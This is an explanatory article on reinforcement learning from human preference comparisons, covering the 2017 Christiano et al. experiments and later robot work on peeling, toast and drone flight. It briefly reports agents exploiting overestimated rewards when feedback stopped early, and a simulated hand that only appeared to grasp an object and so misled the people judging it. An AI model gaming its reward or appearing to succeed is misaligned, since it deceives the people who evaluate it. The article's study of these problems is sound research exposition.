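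The person never says which of the five steps made the difference, so this has to be inferred from many comparisons. If the person consistently prefers clips without browning egg, whatever else the robot does, the easiest way to reduce the loss is to give browning egg a low reward wherever it appears. The formula also gives every step in a clip the same weight, which assumes the person doesn't care whether the browning comes early or late.

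### Making it work with few answers

People sometimes press the wrong key. Under the plain formula, a single slip can be very costly. If the totals differ by 10 points and the person picks the worse clip by accident, the loss is 10, and training would distort the reward model to reduce it. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Half of these random answers favour each clip, so the prediction becomes

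0.9 × P + 0.05

For the two egg clips this gives 0.79 instead of 0.82:

| Person's answer | Loss with the plain formula | Loss with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clip 1, soft curds | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Clip 2, browning egg | 1.70 | 1.54 |
| Tie | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Can't tell | left out | left out |

The difference is small here, but the predicted probability can now never fall below 5%, so the loss on any one answer can't exceed about 3.0. In *Programming by Feedback* (2014), Schoenauer, Akrour and colleagues had already built a system that allowed for the user's limited competence.

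A neural network can easily memorise a few hundred answers without learning anything general about what people prefer. To guard against this, the system trains several reward models, usually three, and averages their scores. Each model is trained on a different random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement. With 700 comparisons, each sample contains about 440 different ones, some of them more than once. The system tests the model on the remaining 260 or so. If the loss on these is much higher than on the training sample, the system increases a penalty on large weights in the network.

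The system rescales each model's rewards before averaging them, because averaging would make little sense if one model's scores ran from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 100. It also adjusts the combined reward to have a mean of zero and a constant spread, so the reinforcement learning algorithm can use its usual settings even as the reward changes.

### Choosing which clips to show

With several reward models, the system can also identify where more feedback would help. It draws about ten times as many pairs of clips as it will show the person, uses each model to predict the person's choice, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions differ most.

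Suppose the three models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that a person will prefer folding to stirring at a certain moment. All three fit the earlier answers but make different predictions here, so a new answer will correct at least one. If all three give 0.9, the person's answer will probably just confirm the prediction. If all three give 0.5, the clips may be about equally good. With a single model, we couldn't tell this case from one in which the model had too little data, because it would give 0.5 in both.

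Wilson and colleagues had found that in their version of the hill-climbing car problem, 50 carefully chosen questions worked better than 500 random ones. Random pairs often showed nearly identical behaviour, and later questions tended to repeat earlier ones. But on two of their four tasks, including balancing a bicycle, careful selection barely helped. Christiano and colleagues call their own rule for choosing questions a crude approximation and found that it worsened performance on some tasks. They would have preferred to estimate how much each answer was likely to improve the result, but left that to later work.

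### Why people keep answering

The robot's behaviour changes as it learns, so comparisons collected at the start soon stop covering what it does. Early clips of the egg robot might show it missing the pan or waving the spatula in the air. The reward model can learn from these clips that touching the egg is better than not touching it, but it can't learn much about browning, because the robot hasn't yet cooked anything. If people stopped giving feedback at this point, the model would have to extrapolate once the egg began to brown, and training would push the policy to exploit any outcome whose reward the model overestimated. Leike and colleagues report that stopping feedback early did lead to this kind of behaviour.

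The questions become less frequent as training goes on. In the simulated robot tasks, the rate fell to half its starting level after two million steps and to a quarter after six million. In the Atari games, the system trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 answers, to give enough weight to the agent's current behavior.

### Why not ask for a score?

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare two clips rather than score each one, mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. A perfectly consistent score out of ten could carry three bits of information, while a comparison carries at most about one if ties are rare. But people aren't perfectly consistent, which reduces the advantage of scores.

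Scores can drift even when the person is paying attention. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, though they hadn't tested this. Later experiments found that people reward and punish an agent based on how well it does relative to their expectations. The first egg that isn't burnt might get an eight, and an identical egg might get a four a week later. A reward model trained on both scores would have to fit two different values for the same result, whereas a person comparing the two eggs side by side can call it a tie.

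Comparisons also make prediction easier. In some tasks, the true reward varies so widely that a network trained to match it mainly learns to fit the extremes. With comparisons, the network only has to get the difference between two clips' total rewards roughly right. People can provide several comparisons at once by ranking more than two clips. Stanford's *Learning Rewards*, a set of course slides, describes a version that uses every pair in a ranking, so four ranked clips give six comparisons.

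The length of the clips is a compromise. Watching two complete runs of Dry-AIREC at normal speed would take over six minutes and produce one answer. In that time, a person could answer 70 to 120 questions about short clips, at three to five seconds per question. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues, but used less than ten times as much human time.

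Even a single frame takes people a moment to understand, so Christiano and colleagues chose roughly the shortest clip length at which judging time had begun to grow in proportion to the clip. Their clips lasted between one and two seconds, which suits a running robot. An egg changes more slowly, and a robot that leaves it alone for two seconds looks harmless even if the egg is about to burn. A cooking robot would probably need longer or sped-up clips.

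Clips that start in different states cause another problem. A person may prefer a clip because the egg already looked good at the start, rather than because of what the robot did in it. Contractors comparing clips of Atari games were therefore told not to worry about how the agent got into its situation and to judge only what they saw happen.

### What the answers leave open

Even an unlimited number of comparisons doesn't determine the reward completely, because two different rewards can produce exactly the same preferences, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. This is harmless if both rewards lead to the same behaviour.

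If the clips are equally long, we can't tell from the answers whether a constant has been added to the reward at every step. Adding 1 per step raises the totals of the two egg clips from 2.0 and 0.5 to 7.0 and 5.5, but the difference is still 1.5, so every prediction stays the same. The constant doesn't matter if all runs last equally long, because it adds the same amount to each. But if the robot decides when the egg is done, a large positive constant would give it a reason to keep cooking, and a large negative one would give it a reason to stop at once.

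Christiano and colleagues didn't face this problem because they had removed early endings from their tasks to avoid revealing the goal. If a run stops whenever the robot falls over, the robot can learn that falling matters without any human feedback. An engineer training the egg robot could fix the length of each run, or ask people to compare clips of different lengths so that the constant affects the difference between the totals.

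The scale of the reward depends on how noisy the person's choices are assumed to be. A more general version of the formula multiplies the difference in totals by β, the same measure of consistency that appears in models of demonstrators:

P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (R₁ − R₂)))

If people choose the soft curds 82% of the time, β × (R₁ − R₂) must be 1.5. The difference between the totals is then 1.5 with β = 1, as in the 2017 formula, and 0.5 with β = 3. The same policies are best under both rewards, because one reward is three times the other.

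Comparisons can reveal a potential-based shaping term that demonstrations hide, because the term changes a clip's total reward but not the demonstrator's behaviour. Suppose the potential is worth 10 points for fully set egg, and the share of egg that has set rises from 20% to 25% in clip 1 and from 20% to 40% in clip 2. The shaping term adds 0.5 to the first total and 2.0 to the second. Both totals become 2.5, and the predicted preference for clip 1 falls from 82% to 50%. A reward model with this term would make the wrong prediction, and enough human answers would reveal the error.

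People's occasional disagreements are also useful, because they can help show how much better one result is than another. If the reward depends only on whether the finished dish is excellent, decent or burnt, a perfectly consistent person's comparisons would reveal the order of the three results but not the distances between them, which the robot may need. For example, a risky method might make an excellent egg half the time and a burnt one otherwise, while a cautious method always makes a decent egg. If the three results are worth 3, 2 and 0 points, the cautious method is better, with 2 points against an average of 1.5. If they are worth 3, 1 and 0, the risky method is better, with an average of 1.5 points against 1.

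The Bradley–Terry model estimates the gaps between values from how often people choose each result. A decent egg would beat a burnt one 88% of the time with the first set of values and 73% with the second. But hardly anyone prefers a burnt egg, and when people's answers are nearly unanimous, a large gap and a very large one fit them almost equally well. The penalty on the network's weights then strongly influences how big the gap becomes.

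### A choice between two things

The exponential formula for comparisons closely resembles the one for a noisily rational cook, and for good reason. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that both are cases of a single model. In its simplest form, a person picks an option *c* from a set of options *C* with probability

P(c) = exp(β × reward of c) ÷ (sum of exp(β × reward) over every option in C)

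This model of choice reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula when the person chooses between two clips, and it describes a demonstration when the options are every trajectory the person could have produced. Switching the robot off is also a choice, between a trajectory in which the robot stops where it is and one in which it carries on. So a robot that learns from comparisons still depends on a model of the person.

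In a comparison, the robot knows which options the person chose between, whereas in a demonstration it has to assume them. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can lead to a worse reward. This happened to the robot that watched the slow cook and concluded that he liked brown edges. If it instead shows him two clips, one with clean edges and one with brown, his slow hands don't matter and he picks the clean edges.

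People can also compare behaviors that no person could perform, such as the one-legged robot's attempts at a backflip. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a form of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in which the person can take part only by stating preferences.

A single comparison reveals less than a good demonstration. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, one answer rules out only the weights on one side of a plane. It also gives no information about features the clips share, so comparing two clips with equally soft curds can't reveal whether the person cares about softness. A demonstration counts as a choice over every other trajectory, so it can rule out many more rewards.

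Jeon and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback in simulated grid worlds, where an algorithm chose the questions and a simulated person answered without errors. Demonstrations worked better early on, when little was known about the reward, while comparisons worked better later, for working out the details. Using both left less uncertainty about the reward than demonstrations alone and took fewer questions than comparisons alone.

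They also worked through an example with a robot arm that had to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. A hand-written reward produced good movements in two training layouts, but many rewards were still possible, and some of them led to bad movements in other layouts. After the person improved one of the robot's movements and answered one comparison, every remaining reward gave the right movement in all four layouts.

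For scrambled eggs, this suggests starting with recordings of a cook and using comparisons to decide how soft the curds should be. The backflipping robot has no recordings, so people first have to judge which of two falls looks slightly more like the beginning of a flip.

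## What did the 2017 experiments show?

Christiano and colleagues tested their method mostly on tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. In a few other experiments, including the backflip, they taught behaviour that had no ready-made reward. The hidden-reward tests measure performance more reliably, but the other experiments are closer to teaching a robot to scramble an egg, which has no ready-made reward either.

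### Hiding the reward

The researchers used seven Atari games and eight robot tasks in a physics simulator called MuJoCo. The robot tasks ranged from balancing a pole on a cart to making a four-legged "ant" walk.

The agent could have picked up the goal from other clues, so the researchers removed them. They blanked out the score on every Atari screen and the speedometer in the driving game Enduro. They also removed the signals that a run had ended, which can give away the goal. In most tasks they replaced these signals with a penalty in the hidden reward, which the agent had to learn about from the comparisons. Because nobody can see a torque in a video clip, they also dropped the standard penalty for large motor torques, which made the robot tests easier.

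Contractors did most of the judging, and each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Before judging an Atari game, they had to play it for five minutes. They were told to choose the clip in which "better things happen", and were given a sentence or two on what that meant for each task. For the one-legged robot, called Hopper, the better clip was the one where its centre moved further right. If two clips were nearly tied, the one where its centre was higher was better.

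These instructions were a hand-written specification in English. For a robot arm reaching for a dot, the researchers even explained that being near the dot for part of the clip and far away for the rest was worse than staying at a middling distance throughout. A contractor who follows such a rule is turning the researchers' goal into choices. This makes the experiments a fair test of whether comparisons can convey a goal to a reward model, but a weaker test of whether people can recognise good behaviour that nobody has described.

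The researchers also built an artificial judge, a program that looked up the hidden reward and always chose the clip with the higher total. It answered instantly, which made it practical to repeat experiments several times.

### Robots: close to the real reward

With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched the average performance of ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight robot tasks, although their training was less stable and varied more.

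Agents trained with 1,400 artificial comparisons did slightly better than agents trained directly on the true reward. This is odd, because the comparisons were based only on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model gave positive scores to behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward, which would make the learned reward easier to learn from. In the conference version, they add that the cause may instead be subtle changes in the relative scale of the rewards, or the bonus they gave agents for varying their actions. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

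Human answers were usually a little less useful than artificial ones. Depending on the task, they ranged from half as efficient to equally efficient, so in the worst case 700 human answers were about as useful as 350 artificial ones.

The ant was an exception, with human feedback clearly outperforming the true reward. The researchers told the contractors to judge first by whether each robot was standing upright, and to compare speed to the right only if both were upright or neither was. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but this was simply added to the other terms and didn't help as much. Human feedback did better partly because the researchers had written better instructions for people than for the computer. Writing "upright first, then speed" is much easier than finding weights that have the same effect.

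Later work suggests that the robot results depend on the task. *PEBBLE* (2021) rebuilt the 2017 method with a newer learning algorithm and tested it on three harder walking and running tasks, with ten runs of each. The rebuilt version did worse than the same algorithm trained on the true reward, even with more feedback than *PEBBLE*'s own method received. The paper was promoting that competing method, but the method did match its own baseline with 1,400 artificial comparisons, so the shortfall wasn't a limit of comparisons in general.

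The modest gap between human and artificial answers has held up better. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports average scores of 75.5 with human answers and 78.6 with artificial ones, across seven sets of recorded robot data with five runs on each. Most of the difference came from a simulated walking robot.

### Atari: mixed results

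The Atari games were harder. The table compares agents trained on artificial answers with ordinary reinforcement learning:

| Game | Result with artificial answers |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Matched it or came close with 3,300 answers |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Came close eventually, but learned more slowly |
| Space Invaders | Never matched it, but often passed the first level |
| Breakout | Never matched it, scoring about 20, or 50 with enough answers |
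| Enduro | Learned with difficulty, as ordinary reinforcement learning did |

The researchers then collected 5,500 human comparisons for each game. On most games, these worked about as well as the same number of artificial comparisons or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 artificial ones. Christiano and colleagues attribute the shortfall to mistakes, disagreements between contractors, and the uneven pace of the work. When many answers arrive at once, they all describe the agent's behaviour at one stage of training.

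On Qbert, a game about hopping around a pyramid of blocks to change their colour, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level. The researchers think short clips of the game may be too confusing to judge. Leike and colleagues go further in DeepMind's announcement, saying the method failed to work at all in games like Qbert and Breakout.

In Enduro, by contrast, the agent trained on human feedback beat the baseline algorithm. The player has to overtake other cars, and an agent that steers at random hardly ever does, so the baseline rarely earned a reward to learn from. People, however, tended to reward any progress towards passing a car. Leike and colleagues call the result superhuman, but it was only comparable to what DQN, an older learning algorithm, had achieved with the game's own score. Human feedback therefore made up for a weakness of this particular baseline.

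In effect, the contractors were shaping the reward. Many of the trained participants in Booth and colleagues' study tried to do the same with numbers and ended up with agents that never ate. Comparing clips makes it easier to give credit for progress because the person doesn't have to work out how the credit will add up. Giving credit for progress could also help with eggs, since a person would probably prefer a clip of egg starting to set to one of egg still in its shell.

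### The backflip

Hopper is a simulated figure with a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation page, *Hopper*. It moves by turning three joints, and it can't fall sideways because it is two-dimensional. The usual task is to hop forward, but Christiano and colleagues wanted it to do backflips.

The researchers gave the feedback themselves. About 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, were enough for the robot to learn to flip backwards, land upright and repeat. Each comparison used two 1.5-second clips, so the researchers saw at most 45 minutes of film, or about 1% of the robot's 70 hours of simulated experience.

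OpenAI also published the hand-written reward that the researchers had spent two hours on. In words, it is

reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × motor power + 0.05 × backward speed)

All the terms are calculated from the robot's 11 observations and three motor commands. Backward spin is how fast the torso is rotating, with backward counted as positive. Height is measured at the torso. Motor power is each motor's command multiplied by the speed of its joint, summed over the three motors, so it is high when the motors push the joints in the direction they are already moving. Backward speed is how fast the torso is travelling backward.

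Everything in the brackets multiplies the spin, so a robot that stands still earns nothing, however tall it stands. Suppose the robot is spinning backwards at 5 radians a second, a little under one turn a second. At a height of 1.5 metres, with a motor power of 2 and a backward speed of 1 metre a second, it earns

5 × (1 + 0.45 + 0.2 + 0.05) = 8.5

If it makes the same turn while sprawled at a height of half a metre, with no motor power or backward speed, it still earns 5 × 1.15 = 5.75. The formula rewards a high, energetic flip, but it has no term for landing on the foot or for how the flip looks. Also, if the joints turned fast enough against the motors, the number in brackets would become negative, and the robot would briefly earn points for spinning forwards.

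The researchers themselves considered this formula's backflip less elegant than the one learned from people. OpenAI published animations of both so that readers could judge, but nobody asked independent viewers to compare them.

Learning from comparisons did less well in an outside test. In *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback*, Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019) trained Hopper to do as many backflips as possible in eight seconds. The robot did two with the hand-written reward and one when it learned from comparisons. It also did two with their own method, in which people rated how closely its movements matched a video. But they collected only 350 comparisons, well under half the original number, and a count of flips doesn't measure elegance.

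The hand-written reward formula measures the task only loosely. The robot trained on it scored 19,860 and the robot trained on the video scored 3,365 by the same formula, yet both completed two flips. Most of the difference must have come from something other than the flips, such as the motor power.

Researchers still used the formula in later work. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) uses it as an artificial judge to decide which of two attempted backflips is better. So experts could specify a backflip, at least roughly, in two hours. The 2017 comparison supports only the claim that judging clips was quicker than writing a formula and gave a result the researchers liked better.

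Later methods needed less feedback or taught harder flips. *PEBBLE* taught Hopper a backflip with 50 comparisons, and *Preference Transformer* (2023) taught it a double backflip with 300. An agent whose reward model scored each moment separately failed to learn the double flip, because the reward depends on how many turns the robot has already made. The 2017 reward model for robots also scored each moment separately. A cooking robot would have the same problem with salt, since the current camera image doesn't show whether the robot has already added any.

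### One leg and level traffic

The researchers taught two other new behaviours. With 800 comparisons, made in under an hour, a simulated two-legged runner called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg. With about 1,300 comparisons, an Enduro agent learned to keep level with other cars instead of overtaking them.

The Enduro agent stayed almost exactly level with moving cars for a substantial part of each run, although changes in the background disrupted this behaviour. The game's score rewards overtaking, so the agent could only have learned to stay level from people's answers. Staying level was also easier to check than a backflip's elegance, because the researchers could look at how far the car was from its neighbours.

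### What happens without each part

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They used the artificial judge for all the tests, with five runs for each robot task and usually three for each Atari game.

The most revealing change was to collect all the feedback at the start. In Pong, where each player tries to knock a ball past the other's paddle, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score any. It played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of movements.

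The reward model had learned only part of the goal. A beginner at Pong misses most balls and seldom scores, so early clips probably show many points being lost and few being won.

Replacing clips with single frames also hurt performance on the robot tasks. A longer clip gave the reward model more information than a single frame, but less per frame watched. *PEBBLE* found the same advantage for longer clips on a four-legged walking task.

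The robots learned much less well when the artificial judge gave the exact total reward for each clip instead of a preference between clips, but in the Atari games neither kind of feedback was reliably better. These tests don't show how well people give scores, because the artificial judge's scores were perfect.

### What it cost

Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari experiment cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour. The computing figure covers about a day on a machine rented for $700 a month. The labour figure covers 5,000 comparisons, or roughly five hours of work at the US minimum wage. Since the two costs were similar, they argued that cutting the number of comparisons further would bring diminishing returns.

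An Atari agent trained for 50 million steps with 5,500 human answers, or about one answer for every 9,000 steps. Paying people to give feedback on every step would have been far too expensive.

*Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018) describes a programmer's work rebuilding the 2017 system as a side project, which took eight months and about $850 of computing. Twice, a code change determined whether training succeeded, even though the reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences looked the same before and after the change. Accurate predictions of people's choices therefore don't guarantee that a policy can learn from the reward.

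For a cooking robot, practice would cost much more than the hour of someone's time needed to compare the clips. Seventy hours of experience cost little in a simulator, but in that time Dry-AIREC, the egg-scrambling robot, would cook between 1,000 and 1,400 pans of egg.

### From the backflip to the egg

The robot benchmarks and Atari games show that comparisons can replace an existing reward, often with little loss in performance. The egg example is used to claim that comparisons also work where no reward can be written. Only the three new behaviours test that claim directly, and the researchers judged the results by eye.

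Contractors taught the tasks with known rewards, using written instructions, although a researcher labelled two of the eight robot tasks because time was short. The researchers, who were experts, gave the feedback for the behaviours without known rewards. No experiment therefore combined a goal that people can only recognise with a teacher who isn't an expert.

Every curve for human feedback on the benchmarks also comes from a single run. This is a weakness because reinforcement learning results can vary widely between runs. When Rahtz repeated a successful run on the very simple task of moving a dot to the centre of a square, the same settings worked only one time in three. The artificial-judge results deserve more confidence because they are averages of three or five runs, but an artificial judge can only be used when somebody has already written a reward.

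People who judge a behavior by watching it can also be misled. OpenAI reported a simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object. The risk is smaller with a backflip, because almost everything that matters is visible, than with a scrambled egg, where much of what matters can't be seen.

Dario Amodei, one of the researchers, told The Register that the results were limited to very simple environments (*OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*, 2017). The same article gives cooking a meal as an example of a task that would need more feedback and could be expensive.

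The best later evidence for the 2017 claim comes from *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025), in which a small drone learned to fly repeated vertical loops in a simulator, using 1,000 comparisons from one person. Training and labelling took 4 hours and 43 minutes, and the real drone then flew the loops without further training. It also learned a vertical figure of eight from human comparisons alone.

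The person who made the comparisons had also written a reward for the loops. Excluding ties, that reward agreed with the person's choices only 60.7% of the time, while chance would give about 50%. Merk and colleagues conclude that the reward missed qualities such as smoothness and timing. Some of the disagreement may also come from the person's own inconsistency, but they don't report how often the same person would give the same answer twice. Either way, someone who knew what they wanted had trouble writing it down, much as the 2017 argument predicts.

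The drone could practise in a simulator because the physics of flight is well understood. To train an egg robot the same way, engineers would need a simulator that shows how beaten egg sets, tears and browns in a hot pan, accurately enough for people to judge the result from a video.

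## Do robots that handle food learn from feedback, demonstrations or both?

A robot that peels fruit and vegetables and another that serves toast, two of the clearest recent examples, learned from both demonstrations and feedback. Each started with demonstrations, because feedback alone is a slow way to begin.

Suppose a person had to teach Dry-AIREC to scramble eggs only by comparing clips of its movements. At first, those movements would be nearly random. One clip might show the spatula swinging past the cooker, and another the spatula tapping the worktop. The person couldn't tell which was better, so the system would learn nothing from the pair. Training was easier to start with the one-legged robot, because some of its falls already looked a little like backflips.

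Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, describe a "bootstrapping paradox" in which the robot needs a reward before it does anything relevant to the task, but the system can learn that reward only by comparing relevant behaviour. On simulated tasks such as opening a drawer, they had an AI model write a rough temporary reward from simple measurements, such as the distances between objects. When the robot stopped improving on that reward, they switched to the one learned from comparisons. In one set of tests with an artificial judge, this switch and some extra random exploration raised the final success rate from about 25% to 88%.

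An engineer could give the egg robot a similar start by rewarding it for bringing the spatula to the pan. A demonstration gives the robot much more, because it shows the whole task.

### Demonstrations and comparisons in Atari games

A year after the original experiments, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined demonstrations with human comparisons in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They thought comparisons had two weaknesses. Random exploration produces clips too similar for a person to give useful feedback on, and a person comparing clips provides only a few hundred bits of information an hour.

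An expert game tester first recorded three to nine rounds of each of nine games, and the agent learned to imitate them. A judge then compared pairs of clips of the imitating agent, usually 6,800 pairs or some fraction of that. The agent practised with the resulting reward model while the judge made more comparisons. In some experiments, the system also created comparisons automatically by pairing each early clip of the agent with a clip of the expert and marking the expert's as better.

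Combining feedback with demonstrations beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, with only about 1,000 comparisons. Without demonstrations, the agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring. In Qbert, about 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without them. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play, and a single recorded round often made a clear difference.

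Comparisons also let the agent outscore its teacher in some games. The expert averaged −8 points at Pong and 641 at Enduro, while agents trained with the free comparisons averaged 19 and about 1,200. But in Montezuma's Revenge, the agent averaged about 3,000 points even after thousands of comparisons, while the expert averaged 33,220.

Bad demonstrations did some harm. In Enduro, where the expert was a weak player, agents did better without them. In Breakout, the expert never used the trick of tunnelling behind the wall of bricks, and automatically ranking the expert's clips above the agent's lowered the agent's score. A similar rule in a kitchen would teach the robot that a cook's rubbery eggs are better than any it makes itself.

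A program that knew the game's score made most of the comparisons. Human contractors, who had one run per game, did about as well in most games but clearly worse in three. In Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball over scoring points. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised the character's death, which doesn't lower the score, and the agent became passive. People's tendency to reward signs of progress had helped in Enduro in 2017, but here it sometimes trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour. The contractors also made plain mistakes in 5% to 10% of their answers.

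### A robot that peels with a knife

A robot that handles real food must also control its contact with the food. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Peel with a Knife*, taught a seven-jointed robot arm to peel cucumbers, apples and potatoes with a knife fixed to its end. A peeler controls the depth of the cut mechanically, but a knife slips off or digs in unless the arm keeps adjusting its force and angle. A good peel, like soft scrambled egg, is easier to recognise than to describe in a formula.

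The researchers first needed a way to demonstrate peeling. They tried several methods on cucumbers, with ten strokes for each, and scored every stroke out of 9, counting anything above 3 as a success. A planning program that followed the cucumber's surface, with a person correcting the knife's angle, succeeded in 20% of strokes. Virtual-reality controllers did no better, because the operator couldn't hold them steadily enough. Steering with a SpaceMouse, a desktop knob that the operator pushes and twists, succeeded every time. Its strokes scored 8.5 on average and took an average of 46 seconds.

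Guiding the arm by hand was the quickest way to demonstrate peeling, taking only 14 seconds, and it also succeeded every time. But when the arm replayed the hand-guided movements by itself, every stroke failed. A person guiding the arm also affects how much it gives way when the knife meets resistance, and the researchers couldn't recover this from the recording.

The final policies learned from peeling strokes demonstrated with a SpaceMouse: 50 for cucumbers, 150 for apples and 200 for potatoes (33 potatoes, at about six strokes each). Copying these demonstrations was enough for the robot to peel cucumbers successfully in all ten trials. It was less reliable with potatoes and with apples, which are slippery and sharply curved.

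For these two, an expert rated the demonstrations in two ways. Every half second of a stroke received one of six thickness labels, and each whole stroke received a score from 0 to 9 for its length, smoothness and general appearance. The researchers then converted the labels into numbers between 0 and 1. On an apple, the ideal thickness is worth 1, slightly too thick is worth 0.8, and clearly too thick or too thin is worth 0.3. The reward at each moment is

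reward = 0.85 × (value of the thickness) + 0.15 × (value of the whole stroke)

If a stroke is worth 0.9, the reward for a slightly thick moment in it is 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.9, or about 0.82. If the cut is far too thick, the reward is zero however good the rest of the stroke is.

This formula is hand-written, but its inputs are a person's judgements rather than sensor readings. A neural network learns to predict the formula's result from the robot's observations and movements. On strokes held back from training, the network ranked over 90% of pairs in the same order as the expert's ratings.

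The reward model learns to match these ratings rather than to predict comparisons. Christiano and colleagues had avoided scores because people find it hard to give them consistently. Lin and colleagues reduced that problem by using a fixed scale with a picture for each grade and a single expert, so the robot learned one person's idea of a good peel.

The last stage of training leaves the original policy frozen and adds a small network that corrects it:

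final movement = copied movement + correction

The correction is trained to close the gap between the frozen policy's action and the demonstrator's action at the same moment. Moments with a higher reward count for more, in proportion to exp(β × reward). With β = 3, an invented value, a moment with a reward of 0.9 counts about eight times as much as one with a reward of 0.2. A penalty on large corrections keeps the arm close to the movements it has already learned.

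At this stage the robot copies the same demonstrations again, with more weight on the good parts. It doesn't learn by trial and error, and the expert doesn't rate the robot's own attempts. The extra weighting can raise the robot's peeling from the demonstrator's average towards the demonstrator's best, but gives it no obvious way to go further.

| Training | Apples peeled | Average score | Potatoes peeled | Average score |
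|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 3 of 5 | 3.8 | 4 of 5 | 5.9 |
| With thickness labels only | 2 of 5 | 3.8 | 3 of 5 | 4.0 |
| With whole-stroke scores only | 0 of 5 | 1.4 | 3 of 5 | 4.4 |
| With both | 5 of 5 | 7.1 | 5 of 5 | 7.3 |

Success rose from 60% to 100% on apples and from 80% to 100% on potatoes, a difference of two apples and one potato. The 95% confidence intervals overlap. For apples, the interval was 23% to 88% before the correction and 57% to 100% after it. The average scores are better evidence of an improvement, especially the rise from 3.8 to 7.1 on apples.

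Neither kind of rating helped by itself. The thickness labels don't capture breaks in the peel, and a score for the whole stroke doesn't show where it went wrong. An egg robot would probably need both kinds too, because a single rating of the finished dish wouldn't show which minute of cooking had dried out the eggs.

The skill carried over to some new foods. The apple policy peeled pears in nine of ten trials, and the potato policy peeled daikon radishes in eight. The cucumber policy peeled courgettes in only five, and it failed on apples.

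### Toast, and the trouble with "better overall"

A single rating or comparison can hide a disagreement about what matters. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, had a robot arm move a slice of toast from a tray to a plate. The robot might pick up the toast with its gripper in one run, which is unhygienic, and use the spatula properly but drop the toast in another. People asked which run is better overall could reasonably choose either, and the reward model would get no information about which quality decided the answer.

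The researchers therefore asked people to compare runs on one named quality at a time. For the toast task, annotators chose the qualities themselves and used 41 labels for things like speed, hygiene and damage to the toast. They compared 295 pairs of videos and gave nearly 1,500 judgements. For a second task, in which the robot set a table with two plates, cutlery and a cup, the researchers fixed the list of qualities in advance. It covered the placement of each item, the formality of the setting, and how carefully the robot moved.

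The reward model is a vision-language model that receives the video and a question such as "What is the score for hygiene?" It learns from the answers using the same formula as in 2017, applied to each quality separately. Its score at each moment depends on everything the robot has done so far, so in principle it could reflect that the egg is already salted.

The policy also learns differently from the one in 2017. It starts from a general robot policy and trains on both good and bad runs, with each run's scores written into the robot's instructions. A run might have a speed score of 0.5 and a hygiene score of −2.1, measured in standard deviations from the average. The policy learns which movements go with which scores. After training, the robot is given instructions that specify high scores. Annotators can then compare the new runs, and the cycle repeats.

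Torne and colleagues had the robot attempt each task 20 times with each method:

| Training | Table setting | Toast | Average over four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 68% | 15% | 31% |
| Demonstrations and the robot's own successful runs | 65% | 30% | 37% |
| Overall preference, same number of video pairs | 64% | 0% | 33% |
| Overall preference, about as many judgements | 77% | 10% | 34% |
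| Separate named qualities | 94% | 70% | 75% |

The other two tasks were folding shorts and putting a cube into a chosen bowl. The gain of 38 percentage points is over the runner-up, which copied successful runs and used no preferences. Asking annotators for an overall preference did slightly worse on average than copying successful runs, even when they compared about five times as many pairs of toast videos. The robots trained on success alone tended to put the plates in the right place but drop them.

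Asking several separate questions about each pair of videos also cut the time per answer by almost half, because watching the videos takes most of an annotator's effort. People's questions changed as the robot improved. When it was learning to fold shorts, annotators first judged whether it made each fold at all, and later judged wrinkles and alignment. With an overall score, this change in standards could have looked like inconsistency.

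The method can combine qualities that never appeared together in the demonstrations. In a simulated task, a robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, but all the fast demonstrations used the left-hand peg. The policy trained on separate qualities took 253 steps, while policies trained on an overall preference took over 390. An egg robot might likewise learn speed from one cook and softness from another.

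But separating the qualities doesn't settle how to trade them off. Somebody has to choose the target scores when the robot is working, which Torne and colleagues acknowledge they haven't automated. If the fastest way to cook an egg also makes it tougher, no robot may be able to meet a request for both the highest speed and the greatest softness.

### Asking about what the demonstrations left out

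Demonstrations can also guide the questions asked afterward. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) builds on work by Bıyık and colleagues at Stanford, who used demonstrations to form a first estimate of the reward and then refined it with comparisons. This order is consistent with Jeon and colleagues' simulation results.

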